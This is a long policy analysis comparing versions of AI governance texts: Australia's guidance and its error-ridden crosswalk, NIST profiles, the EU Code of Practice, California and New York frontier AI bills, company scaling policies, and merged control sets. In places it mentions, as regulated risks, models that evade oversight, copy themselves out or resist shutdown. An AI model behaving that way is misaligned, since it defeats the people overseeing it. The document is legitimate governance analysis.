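The Centre states that it has integrated all the practices of the 2024 standard into *Implementation practices*, and it refers users of that standard to a crosswalk at the back. The law firm Allens, in *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025), directs companies that built their governance on the old standard to this crosswalk. Another law firm, White & Case, suggests in *Australia launches new AI guidance* that it may be useful to the same companies.

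The table has 117 rows, one for each of the 116 requirements and an accidental repeat of 4.2.1. Seven rows point to sections that do not exist. We traced where their content went:

| 2024 requirement | Subject | Where the table points | Where the content is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1.5 | Checking disclosure duties under the Online Safety Act | 3.5.2 | 3.4.2 |
| 6.2.5 | Telling users about AI-generated content | 4.6.1–4 | 4.4.1 and a separate guide |
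| 6.2.6 | Reporting safety measures under the Online Safety Act | 3.5.2 | 3.4.2 |
| 7.1.5 | Reviewing people's challenges to the use of AI | 2.4.2 | 2.3.2 |
| 8.1.1 | What developers tell deployers | 4.5.2 | 4.3.2 |
| 8.1.2 | What deployers tell suppliers | 4.5.4 | 4.3.3, in part |
| 9.2.4 | Technical details of each system | 4.5.1 | 4.3.1 |

Another 13 rows refer to an item missing from an existing section or to a heading missing from the introduction. In total, a reader cannot follow the references in 20 rows, or 17% of the table.

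The pattern of errors suggests a clerical cause, not that the Centre deleted sections after promising to keep everything. In most of the seven rows, the last digit is correct and only the section number is wrong, as happens when someone removes or merges a section and the later ones move up. The sections on training and supply-chain accountability also seem to have swapped places, because the table maps old requirements on training to 1.2 and one on supplier accountability to 1.3, while the published text has them the other way round. Some rows are already right, such as the one that maps a staff member's right to raise concerns to practice 2.2.1, but the public's right to do the same is mapped to "2.3.1 a", which does not exist. Someone seems to have started updating the numbers from a draft and not finished.

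Several teams also worked on the text, so such slips were easier to make. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reports in *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)* that one of its research groups led the work on sections 4.2 and 4.4.

A later edition of the National AI Centre's guidance on ai.gov.au reprints the table with the same errors and misnumbers the six practices in section 4.2 as 4.1.2 to 4.1.7. As a result, eleven more rows of the table point to numbers that do not exist, for a total of 31.

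For 18 of the 20 broken rows in the original, a patient reader can find the content elsewhere in the text. The other two, on version control for documents (4.1.3) and auditable logs of monitoring (4.4.3), refer to an introductory passage on "Documentation and record keeping" that *Implementation practices* does not contain. The introduction to *Foundations* advises organisations to document every activity, so the drafters may have moved the passage there. If so, the full version now lacks a general instruction that the beginners' version has, and neither version mentions logs.

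One of the traced rows also lost content. Requirement 8.1.2 had deployers tell their suppliers what they expected to use the system for. Practice 4.3.3 omits this, although developers often lack that information. The rest of the requirement is also weaker, because deployers were "required to share" the listed information and now should share as much as possible.

We found at least seven rows that lead to a real practice on the wrong subject, which makes them harder to spot than broken rows. For example, the row for the old requirement to identify unacceptable uses of AI (2.1.5) leads to a practice on risks from suppliers.

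But the most serious losses are in rows with no error. Requirement 4.3.1 corresponds to practice 5.1.2 in that both are about testing before deployment. However, like any plain crosswalk, the table does not show how much of the old requirement the new practice keeps. A company that used the table to update its red-teaming step would find nothing about red teaming in 5.1.2 and might reasonably conclude that the government no longer expected it. The row should at least have named 5.3.1 too.

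### The beginners' version

*Foundations* is far shorter. It has 30 actions, with 13 under "getting started" and 17 under "next steps". The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, developed it with the Centre. In *New Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), the institute describes a focus on essential practices "rather than adding complexity".

The 13 first actions suit an organisation like the insurer with a website chatbot. The insurer would appoint a senior leader for AI, write a policy, ask its supplier for proof of testing, and run its own tests. It would tell customers that they are talking to a machine, give them a way to challenge a decision, and make sure that a person could shut the system down. Doing all this would deal with many of its main risks.

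The guidance contains very little for a frontier developer. Only one action (3.2) mentions general-purpose AI, and it is a next step on adopting risk processes suited to different kinds of AI. Stress-testing (5.5), independent testing (5.6) and incident analysis (3.5) are also next steps. No action mentions weapons, model weights or reports to a regulator.

The division into two stages also creates a problem for deployers. Organisations that are getting started screen their systems for unacceptable risk (3.1), but only later assess the risks of each use (3.3) and apply controls (3.4). Under action 5.3, which is for beginners, they should match their monitoring to the risk levels "identified in your risk assessment". An organisation that stopped after the first 13 actions would not have a risk assessment, though the Centre's screening tool might serve as a rough substitute.

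*Foundations* is stricter than the full version about who should test higher-risk systems. Action 5.6 suggests that organisations with higher-risk uses consider having a third party test their systems before deployment and regularly afterwards, whereas the corresponding practice in the full version accepts internal reviewers. However, the full version calls for the review outright, rather than only suggesting that organisations "consider" it. Each version therefore includes something the other lacks, even though *Foundations* is nominally a summary of the full version.

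How much these omissions matter depends on who uses *Foundations*. Allens describes *Implementation practices* as the version for organisations with mature governance, technical development capabilities or high-risk uses, so a frontier developer that relied on *Foundations* would be using the wrong document. White & Case notes that the versions divide readers by familiarity with AI, not by size, but the Centre gives small and medium-sized firms and non-profits as examples of readers for *Foundations*. A five-person company with a risky medical product could easily conclude that *Foundations* is meant for it. I think the two-version design is sound, but it would be safer if the first page of *Foundations* told developers and high-risk users to go straight to the other version.

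### Halving, ranking and adding

NIST made a larger cut to its generative AI profile before publication. The April 2024 draft had more than 400 suggested actions, and the final text of July 2024 has about half as many. The final profile still calls for a plan, made before an organisation develops a highly capable model, to test whether the model could assist with weapons or offensive cyber operations. It also calls for a plan to halt development or deployment when the risk is unacceptable. That improves on the subcategories of NIST's general framework, although it is weaker than a requirement to halt.

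The Berkeley profile (Barrett et al.) instead keeps its long text and identifies high-priority steps for readers who cannot do everything. These include red teaming for dangerous capabilities (Measure 1.1), setting thresholds for unacceptable risk (Map 1.5) and deciding whether to proceed (Manage 1.1), the three steps that the Australian revision no longer connects. A priority list has a practical advantage over a condensed text because readers can look up what a step involves in the full guidance, where the original wording is intact.

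Shortened guidance also tends to grow again. The National AI Centre cut labels and watermarks from the main text, leaving one practice that referred to a "forthcoming" guide. That guide, *Being clear about AI-generated content* (2025), followed in December, after consultations on the wider guidance with more than 160 organisations. The later edition of *Implementation practices* refers instead to a web page, *Be clear about AI-generated content*, a short version of the guide that explains labels, watermarks and metadata in a few lines.

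AI agents, which connect to other software and act without a person approving each step, are producing the same growth in guidance. *Letting AI act for you?*, published by Dynamic Business in October 2026, reports that Australia's cyber security agency and its overseas counterparts have issued separate guidance on agents. It advises organisations to start small and widen an agent's access as trust builds. Three weeks later the same outlet published *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents* for small firms. NIST is working on a profile for critical infrastructure. An organisation that chose the Australian guidance because six practices sounded manageable may now also need the guides on content and agents, and the Centre's templates for a policy, a register and risk screening. New documents are often justified, since agents raise problems that chatbots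 do not, but they make the length of any one text a poor measure of the work a framework requires.

### The eight test items in the Australian texts

For a frontier developer, the condensed 2025 text covers more than the longer 2024 text. It is stronger on dangerous capabilities, loss of control, model weights and incident reports, but weaker on thresholds and on withholding a system. A score that counted the items covered would show a clear gain. I would rate the gain lower, because a developer can now follow the guidance, find that its model gives serious help with a biological weapon, and release the model anyway. The change from *Implementation practices* to *Foundations* is a clearer loss for developers, but does little harm to an ordinary deployer.

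In the table, "partly" means that a developer could satisfy the text's related provision without doing everything in the test item. For models used inside the developer, all three versions rely on the broad idea that internal use counts as deployment, and none has a rule for models still in research.

| Test item | 2024 standard | 2025 *Implementation practices* | 2025 *Foundations* |
|---|---|---|---|
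| 1. Dangerous-capability tests before release | Partly: red teaming, no capabilities named (4.3.1) | Mostly: capabilities named as examples, no deadline (5.3.1) | No: general stress-testing, as a next step (5.5) |
| 2. Thresholds that trigger action | Mostly: a threshold or condition for each identified harm (4.2.1) | Partly: criteria for unacceptable risk and termination (3.1.1, 6.2.1) | No: screening only (3.1) |
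| 3. Safeguards against loss of control | No: general human oversight (5.1.2) | Partly: ways to intervene as capabilities emerge (6.1.3) | Partly: points where people can override or shut down a system (6.2) |
| 4. Protection of model weights | No: general cybersecurity (3.1.3) | Partly: protection of models (5.4.2), unclear wording on weights (4.3.2) | No: general cybersecurity (5.4) |
| 5. Rules for models used inside the developer | Partly: internal use counts as deployment | Partly: same definition | Partly: same definition |
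| 6. Evaluation by outsiders | No: independent auditors may be staff (4.5.1) | No: reviewers may be staff (5.3.2) | Partly: "consider" a third party, as a next step (5.6) |
| 7. Reporting of serious incidents | No: existing legal duties and reports to suppliers (3.2.7, 8.1.2) | Mostly: regulators "and/or the public" (3.4.1) | No: internal analysis, as a next step (3.5) |
| 8. A duty to stop or withhold a model | Partly: no deployment until the system meets its criteria (4.3.3) | No: an accountable person decides (5.1.5), and pausing is optional (6.1.3) | No: the means to shut down, but no duty (6.2) |

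## Comparing texts: successive versions of the rules for frontier developers

Frontier developers are a secondary audience for the Australian guidance. Three groups of texts that address them alone exist in successive versions: the European Union's Code of Practice, bills in California and New York, and companies' own safety policies.

The Code of Practice explains how the provider of a model with systemic risk can meet Article 55 of the AI Act, which sets out four duties in only a few lines. Independent experts drafted it for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) presented the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in November, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) completed the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* the following July. Signing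 is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies.

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53. In *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law firm Goodwin calls the earlier bill a stricter version of the new law.

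The table compares the first and last version of each. Numbers in brackets refer to measures and appendices of the Code.

| Test item | EU Code, first draft (2024) | EU Code, final (2025) | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dangerous-capability tests before release | "Best-in-class evaluations" (10.2) | "At least state-of-the-art" evaluations, and a full assessment before release (3.2, 1.2) | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm | Describe the approach to testing and publish summaries of results |
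| 2. Thresholds that trigger action | Tiers of severity, one of them "intolerable" without safeguards (9.3) | Measurable tiers for each of four risks (4.1) | The bill set the limit: an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Describe the thresholds the developer has chosen |
| 3. Safeguards against loss of control | On the list of systemic risks (6.1) | Still on the list, plus measures to stop a model copying itself out (App. 1.4, 4.4) | Be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" | Describe how it manages models that evade oversight |
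| 4. Protection of model weights | Security "proportional" to the risk (12.2) | Security against at least insiders and non-state attackers (6.1) | Protect the model from unauthorised access | Describe how it secures unreleased weights |
| 5. Rules for models used inside the developer | A safety report on any such model it develops (13) | Lighter tests during development, a report only before release (1.2, 7) | Duties begin before training | Describe how it manages internal use and send risk summaries to the state |
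| 6. Evaluation by outsiders | "Sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" (17.1) | Outside evaluation, with two exceptions (App. 3.5) | Yearly audit by an outside auditor | Describe any use of outside assessors |
| 7. Reporting of serious incidents | Serious incidents and near misses, no fixed deadline (18.1) | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days (9.3) | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
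| 8. A duty to stop or withhold a model | Write down the conditions for not proceeding (14.1) | "Only proceed" if the risks are acceptable (4.2) | No release if the risk is unreasonable | None, beyond following its own framework |

On most of these items, the final European text requires more of developers than the first draft did. California's requirements became weaker, with most duties to act replaced by duties to describe what the developer does.

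### Which risks a developer must assess

The European drafters cut the list of risks that every signatory must assess from six to four. The first draft listed cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The final chapter keeps the first three and a narrower version of manipulation.

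Automated research is now part of loss of control, which covers risks from models "autonomously creating or improving AI models". This merger dropped the first draft's concern that automation could greatly speed up AI development, which can happen while people remain in charge. Under the final text, a developer whose staff use a model to double the pace of their research doesn't have to assess that pace as a specified risk, but it does have to tell the AI Office how it uses the model to develop other models (7.1).

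Developers now decide whether discrimination is a systemic risk. Under the final chapter, a signatory lists possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. It draws on examples that include discrimination, privacy and the environment, and then decides which risks are systemic. One essential characteristic of a systemic risk is that it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer could therefore conclude that its model is biased in the same way as older ones and not consider discrimination further.

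The change dates from the third draft, of March 2025, which moved discrimination and privacy to an optional list. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The drafters had argued that other laws dealt with these risks better, but CDT points to gaps in those laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to the company that builds the system, and that company may be unable to change the underlying model. CDT also disputes that such risks are unrelated to capability, citing research in which larger models could be more biased against African American English.

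The Act's definition of systemic risk supports the drafters because it requires a link to high-impact capabilities, but a recital in the same Act names harmful bias among the risks, which supports CDT. CDT has the stronger case on who can do something about the risk. The Berkeley rule assigns a task to whoever has the most information and capability, and the developer knows far more about the training data than its customers do. Leaving the risk to customers changes who the requirement applies to, although the Code doesn't state this change.

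### Outside evaluation

Companies and their critics fought hardest over outside evaluation. The European think tank interface wrote in its *Position Statement* (2025) that mandatory assessment before deployment was still "fiercely contested" in March 2025. The AI Act itself did not provide for such audits, as The Decoder pointed out in *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* when the first draft appeared. A company could therefore object that a guide to complying with the law was adding to it. The think tank held that independent assessment would give the safety process its integrity.

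The first draft called for "sufficient" testing by independent experts without defining the word, and included a question for readers about when such testing might be unnecessary. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, required an outside assessment before release unless the model was sufficiently safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the safeguards as a whole had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft, but it welcomed this requirement because providers would find it harder to exempt themselves.

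Under one of the final chapter's two exceptions, a developer may skip outside evaluation if it looked for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission to the AI Office. The exception accounts for a shortage of evaluators, but a developer in a hurry has little reason to search thoroughly.

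The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, create no materially different risk scenario, and have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. A developer's most capable new model should not normally qualify, so the exception mostly covers models behind the frontier. But the developer may disregard minor increases in capability, and the text doesn't seem to prevent an exempted model from serving as the reference for the next one. Small increases could then add up over several releases without an outsider testing any of them.

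The role of outside evaluators also became narrower. The third draft called for external assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, but the final chapter calls only for the model evaluations. No independent evaluator has to review the developer's conclusion that the risk is acceptable.

The final text is firmer in other respects. It requires independent evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, which rules out the internal assessors that NIST and the Australian guidance allow. After release, the developer must give evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The developer normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

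### Firmer decisions and less disclosure

The rule on stopping changed most. Under the first draft, a developer would write down the conditions in which it would not proceed, but it could also name conditions for going ahead anyway, such as presenting a cost-benefit analysis (14.2). In the third draft, comparing the risks with the developer's criteria would "inform the decision". Under the final chapter, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. The chapter no longer mentions the cost-benefit option. The final wording restores the link between test, threshold and decision that the Australian revision broke.

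The developer still defines "acceptable" for itself. It has to justify the definition, build in a safety margin and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework. When it changes the framework, it must record how and why (1.3). The regulator could therefore see a lax definition, but the Code sets no maximum level of risk for all developers.

For the security of model weights, the third draft named a standard, level SL3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, and mentioned the higher levels SL4 and SL5. Under the final chapter, the developer sets its own "Security Goal", but the minimum is still concrete. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers, and the glossary describes the outside attackers as the equivalent of ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no prior access to the company. Above that minimum, the developer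 need only consider "other expected threat actors".

The final chapter is weaker on models that stay inside the company. The first draft called for a safety report on every systemic-risk model a signatory developed, while the final chapter calls for one before the model goes on the market. The rule on proceeding covers development and internal use, and the developer must run lighter tests throughout. But a company that kept its strongest model for its own staff might not have to send the AI Office a report on it, unless the Commission counted that use as placing the model on the market.

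The treatment of near misses also became weaker. An earlier version would have had signatories report them alongside serious incidents. The current version treats them as a possible reason to update a model's report, or as background data that can appear in a later incident report. But it also adds deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

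Most of the other losses lie outside the eight test items. The first draft had signatories publish their frameworks and safety reports, with redactions, but the final text has them publish summaries "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CDT said similar wording in the third draft made secrecy the default. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, criticised the same draft in its comments, *EU AI Act*, for discouraging developers from sharing their evaluations.

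The first draft gave whistleblower protection its own measure, and the third gave it its own commitment. In the final chapter, not retaliating against whistleblowers is only the last of seven examples of a healthy risk culture. This demotion matters less than it otherwise would because the EU directive on whistleblowers applies whatever the Code says.

In the first draft, the authors had also promised key performance indicators to show whether a company had complied with each measure. By the third draft they had dropped the indicators, saying they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Without indicators, more depends on how the AI Office reads the word "appropriate", which appears throughout the final text.

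The Ada Lovelace Institute's word "diluted" is therefore fair for disclosure, whistleblowing and the range of risks, but it poorly describes the final rules on thresholds, weights and stopping. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy feared that the Code would only legitimise what companies already did (Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*).

### Lighter terms for smaller firms

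The drafters assumed that only a few companies would make models with systemic risk, and they made only narrow concessions to smaller ones. A small or mid-sized firm may put less detail in its report on a model. It may assign oversight of systemic risk to one board member where a larger firm would have a committee, and it can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. According to a recital, the smallest firms may also be exempt from some reporting.

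None of these terms waives a test, a threshold or the rule on proceeding. They make adoption easier by cutting paperwork, so risk-weighted coverage for a small frontier developer stays close to that of the full text. It makes sense to scale a company's reports to its size, but not its tests, because a small company can train a dangerous model.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus mainly moved dates, despite its reputation for deregulation. Dhiman describes the AI Act's demands after the amendments as "stable in kind but volatile in timing". Besides the later dates for high-risk systems, he lists a delay for national regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for trying out AI systems) and new grace periods for transparency and watermarking. The package also added a ban on AI tools for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their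 consent, effective from 2 December 2026.

None of the changes he lists alters Articles 53 and 55, so the duties for general-purpose models still apply, as they have since August 2025, and the eight test items are unaffected. The loss is a delay in other duties, which gives a company that sells stand-alone recruitment software 16 more months to meet the Act's requirements on data, logging and human oversight.

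In the subtitle of *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, Smith (2026) writes that the Commission's separate guidance on which systems count as high-risk "dropped" a clarification on intended purpose. He evidently means "released" rather than "removed", because he goes on to quote the clarification from the guidance. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out the uses that the Act treats as high-risk, the system counts as intended for those uses too and is therefore high-risk.

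This widens the reach of the rules, since the provider of a general-purpose assistant could otherwise avoid them by never mentioning recruitment or credit. It also suggests that a provider can easily avoid the rules by excluding those uses in its contracts, manuals and advertising, leaving compliance to any customer who ignores the exclusion.

### California and New York: from acting to publishing

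SB 1047 would have required developers to implement a written safety protocol before training a model and to be able to shut the model down fully and promptly from that point, according to the official digest in the California Legislature's *SB 1047*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyzes an early version, describes the aim as putting safeguards in place to prevent "critical harms". The bill that reached Newsom would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

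SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models, according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 53*. Because the law says "implement", a developer that published a framework and then ignored it would break the law. The statute lists the topics the framework must address, but the developer decides what to promise under each.

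A company can therefore do things under SB 53 that SB 1047 would have forbidden. It can train a model without any way to shut it down. It can also release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, as long as its framework allows the release and it reports honestly on what it did.

The maximum penalties also fell. Under SB 1047, they were 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024). For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, that would be $50 million and then $150 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2025).

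Supporters of the newer law see this trade as a gain. SB 1047 was criticized for heavy-handed mandates, and Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* calls SB 53 a strategic shift. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a plan to start with structured transparency and collect the evidence that later regulation will need. SB 53 is also arguably easier to enforce. "Unreasonable risk" is a vague standard for a technology with little history of accidents, and a developer might not learn what it meant until a court decided. It is simpler to compare a company's conduct with its own published promises.

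Under the break-even formula, the vetoed bill has no benefit because it has no adopters, so SB 53 beats it at any coverage above zero. The more useful comparison is with a bill slightly stronger than SB 53 that Newsom would still have signed, such as one that kept the outside audit, but nobody knows whether such a bill was possible. The case for transparency first also depends on legislators later using the evidence to set limits. If they never do, the only thresholds will remain those that developers describe.

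New York made the same change in less time. The state's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The amended act is stricter than California's on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours.

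### Company policies

These laws drew on documents that the companies had already written. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the rules built on company frameworks.

The best known of the frameworks is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. GovAI explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

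In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports subject to rules on publication and external review. Duties to plan and report again largely replaced a duty to act, although external review is an improvement on item 6. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the new version would increase the transparency and accountability of the company's decisions.

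Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe. If others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic had also hoped that the industry would agree on the risks, but it never did. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new one as a set of more flexible responses.

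Many outside observers thought that Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them now regard safety commitments from any AI company as worthless. Anthropic may well be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but its competitors were already known in 2023, and a promise that lapses under competitive pressure gives no protection in the situation it was written for. The company's reasoning supports a rule that binds every developer more than it supports having no rule.

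Other companies' revisions were more mixed. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, saying it would handle the subject through other policies. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed and would announce any adjustment. In September 2025 Google DeepMind expanded its Frontier Safety Framework to cover harmful manipulation and models that might resist being directed or shut down, and extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

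Companies can revise these texts much faster than legislators can revise a statute. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records four more versions between April and July 2026. Under a law like SB 53, the state enforces whatever the developer's current framework contains, so it can no longer enforce a promise that the developer has deleted. Under the EU Code, a signatory may drop the word "pause" from its own policy, but it has still agreed not to proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, and it must explain to the AI Office any change in how it decides.

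## Crosswalks, unified control sets and coverage counts

A company subject to several frameworks will seldom compare them clause by clause. It is more likely to look for a comparison table that someone else has made, or a merged list with a coverage figure. Most of these figures measure something other than the coverage that the break-even formula needs, so they can't be used in it directly.

### NIST's crosswalks

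NIST made three of the dozen entries on its *Crosswalk Documents* page, and the rest come from governments, standards committees, a university centre and industry. NIST staff check that each crosswalk reflects the AI framework accurately, but NIST warns that a listing does not imply that either text "comprehensively covers the contents of the other". The only entry involving the EU AI Act dates from January 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and deals with general characteristics of trustworthy AI. The list therefore does not cover the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

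Several of the crosswalks match NIST's framework to ISO/IEC standards, and their level of detail varies. Microsoft matched ISO/IEC 42001 to the framework subcategory by subcategory. INCITS/AI, a US standards committee, matched ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, to the 19 categories, and ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, only to the four functions.

The level of detail affects how much seems to match. In NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, 8 of the 19 categories have a dash instead of a match, including the whole of Manage and all three categories on third parties. That is reasonable for a standard that covers only impact assessment, and readers can see from the dashes what they still have to do. Matching whole functions instead would have left a dash only for Manage and raised the matched share from 58% (11 of 19) to 75% (3 of 4), without a change to either text.

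The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, which NIST also hosts, has only four rows, all with matches. The clause on "Defining risk criteria" appears beside both Map and Measure, so a developer who wants to compare the standard's risk criteria with NIST's requirements on thresholds has to search the 40 subcategories in those two functions. According to a note, the clause on communication and consultation matches nothing in NIST's framework. This seems odd from the titles, because NIST has a category on engaging with "relevant AI actors" (Govern 5).

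Finer detail does not guarantee better matches. In Microsoft's crosswalk to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, again hosted by NIST, all 59 subcategories under Govern, Map and Measure have at least one match. Several of the matches are weak, so a reader could easily be misled into thinking that a certified company has done nearly everything in those functions.

Govern 1.7, for example, calls for procedures for "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely". Its only match is B.6.2.6, which covers operation and monitoring. A company could monitor a system well without deciding who would switch it off, what would replace it, or what would happen to its data. A frontier developer's decommissioning plan would also have to cover the model weights, which someone could still run after the product was withdrawn. An editor who merged the two provisions because of this row and kept the ISO heading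 would end up with a control on monitoring.

Other rows blur requirements that matter more to frontier developers. Microsoft matched NIST's requirement on security and resilience (Measure 2.7) to seven provisions, none of which has "security" in its heading. It matched the decision on whether development or deployment should proceed (Manage 1.1) to provisions on responsible use, intended use, development processes, and verification and validation, but none of their headings refers to a decision to stop.

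Crosswalks can also contain clerical errors. In Australia's official crosswalk, Govern 5.2 appears twice with different matches. B.2.2 is titled "Customers" in one row and "AI policy" in others, and B.3.2 is titled "Management review inputs" in one place and "AI roles and responsibilities" elsewhere. A careful reader can correct these by checking the standard.

### From 154 obligations to 12 controls

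Someone who merges requirements has to decide which ones can share a control. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, who devised *UGAF-ITS* for intelligent transport systems, wrote down an unusually explicit procedure for this. They first broke the three main instruments into 154 separate obligations: 55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 from NIST's framework. They labelled each by subject, type of action, the evidence it needs and the stage at which it applies. Then they put pairs of obligations through three tests:

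- **Intent:** do both call for the same action on the same thing, such as a dataset or a risk register? If not, they stay separate, however similar the wording.
- **Evidence:** would one document satisfy an assessor who asked about either? If not, they can still share a control, but the company has to keep more than one document.
- **Strictness:** would everyone who meets one also meet the other? If so, the stricter one sets the wording. If neither is stricter, the control has to demand both.

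Butt and his colleagues illustrate this with twelve obligations on data. Using the intent test, they separated data quality from the search for unfair bias, since these are different actions, and created two controls. For data quality, they used the strictness test to choose Article 10 of the AI Act, because anyone who satisfies it also satisfies the vaguer ISO controls. Article 10(5), which permits the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias under certain conditions, had no counterpart in the other texts, so they kept it as a separate extension.

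Keeping the strictest version of each requirement is a good way to merge texts, because an editor who does so cannot replace a specific demand with a vague one. For documentation, the AI Act's detailed list of contents becomes the minimum, although ISO and NIST ask for much less. Each control also links back to its sources, so an auditor can recover the original wording.

The published controls do not always meet the standard set by the procedure. Under NIST's Measure 2.6, a company should demonstrate that a system is safe, that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, and that the system can fail safely. *UGAF-ITS* links this measure to a control on data quality and to another on robustness and security, which calls for tests of resilience to "perturbations, adversarial inputs, and cyber threats". A company could pass those tests while the remaining risk exceeded its tolerance. A team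 working from the twelve controls would miss the condition on remaining risk unless it followed the link back to NIST.

Many of the links to ISO/IEC 42001 are also wrong. Annex A of that standard ends at A.10, but six of the twelve controls cite numbers from A.12 to A.18. Two more cite sections that exist but cover other subjects. The accuracy control cites A.9, on responsible use, and the robustness and security control cites A.10, on suppliers and customers. The project's software nevertheless reports 100% traceability, because it checks that each obligation in its own database has a link without checking the cited number against the standard. Butt and his colleagues acknowledge that a clean result does not show whether the mappings agree with expert judgment.

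### What the 91.7% leaves out

*UGAF-ITS* reports as its main result an average coverage of 91.7% for a transport system with AI in vehicles, at the roadside and in the cloud. Butt and his colleagues call this "scoped" coverage because they removed some requirements before counting. They dropped eight of the AI Act's roughly 45 high-risk obligations, on matters such as conformity assessment and CE marking, because no technical control can carry out these regulatory procedures. They also dropped ten of NIST's 72 subcategories, on organisational profiles and stakeholder engagement, because those activities come before any control.

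The table works out the number of obligations covered from the published percentages, and then restores the exclusions.

| Source | Counted | Covered | Published coverage | Excluded beforehand | Coverage with exclusions restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 55 | 52 | 94.5% | 0 | 94.5% |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | 37 | 34 | 91.9% | 8 | 76% |
| NIST's framework | 62 | 55 | 88.7% | 10 | 76% |
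| Average | | | 91.7% | | 82% |

The exclusions are defensible for engineers, but a company that sells a high-risk system still has to complete the conformity assessment, so 82% is the more useful figure for a compliance officer.

The corrected figure still leaves out the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, in Articles 53 and 55, which is a larger omission. Butt and his colleagues took their obligations from Articles 8 to 15 and Annex IV, which deal with high-risk systems, so the duties for general-purpose models were not counted even as gaps. Articles 53 and 55 contain eight main duties for the provider of a model with systemic risk. Adding these to the 45 obligations already counted, and treating none of them as met, would lower coverage of the AI Act to 64%.

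This matters little to a road authority, which doesn't train frontier models. But Butt and his colleagues expect their approach to work for any distributed AI system with several owners, and one case they describe fits a frontier developer well. In that case, a supplier ships a model's weights and operates nothing. Their scheme assigns controls to whoever runs the vehicles, roadside equipment or cloud service, so it assigns none to this supplier. They call the problem "ownership ambiguity" and leave the customer to settle it by contract.

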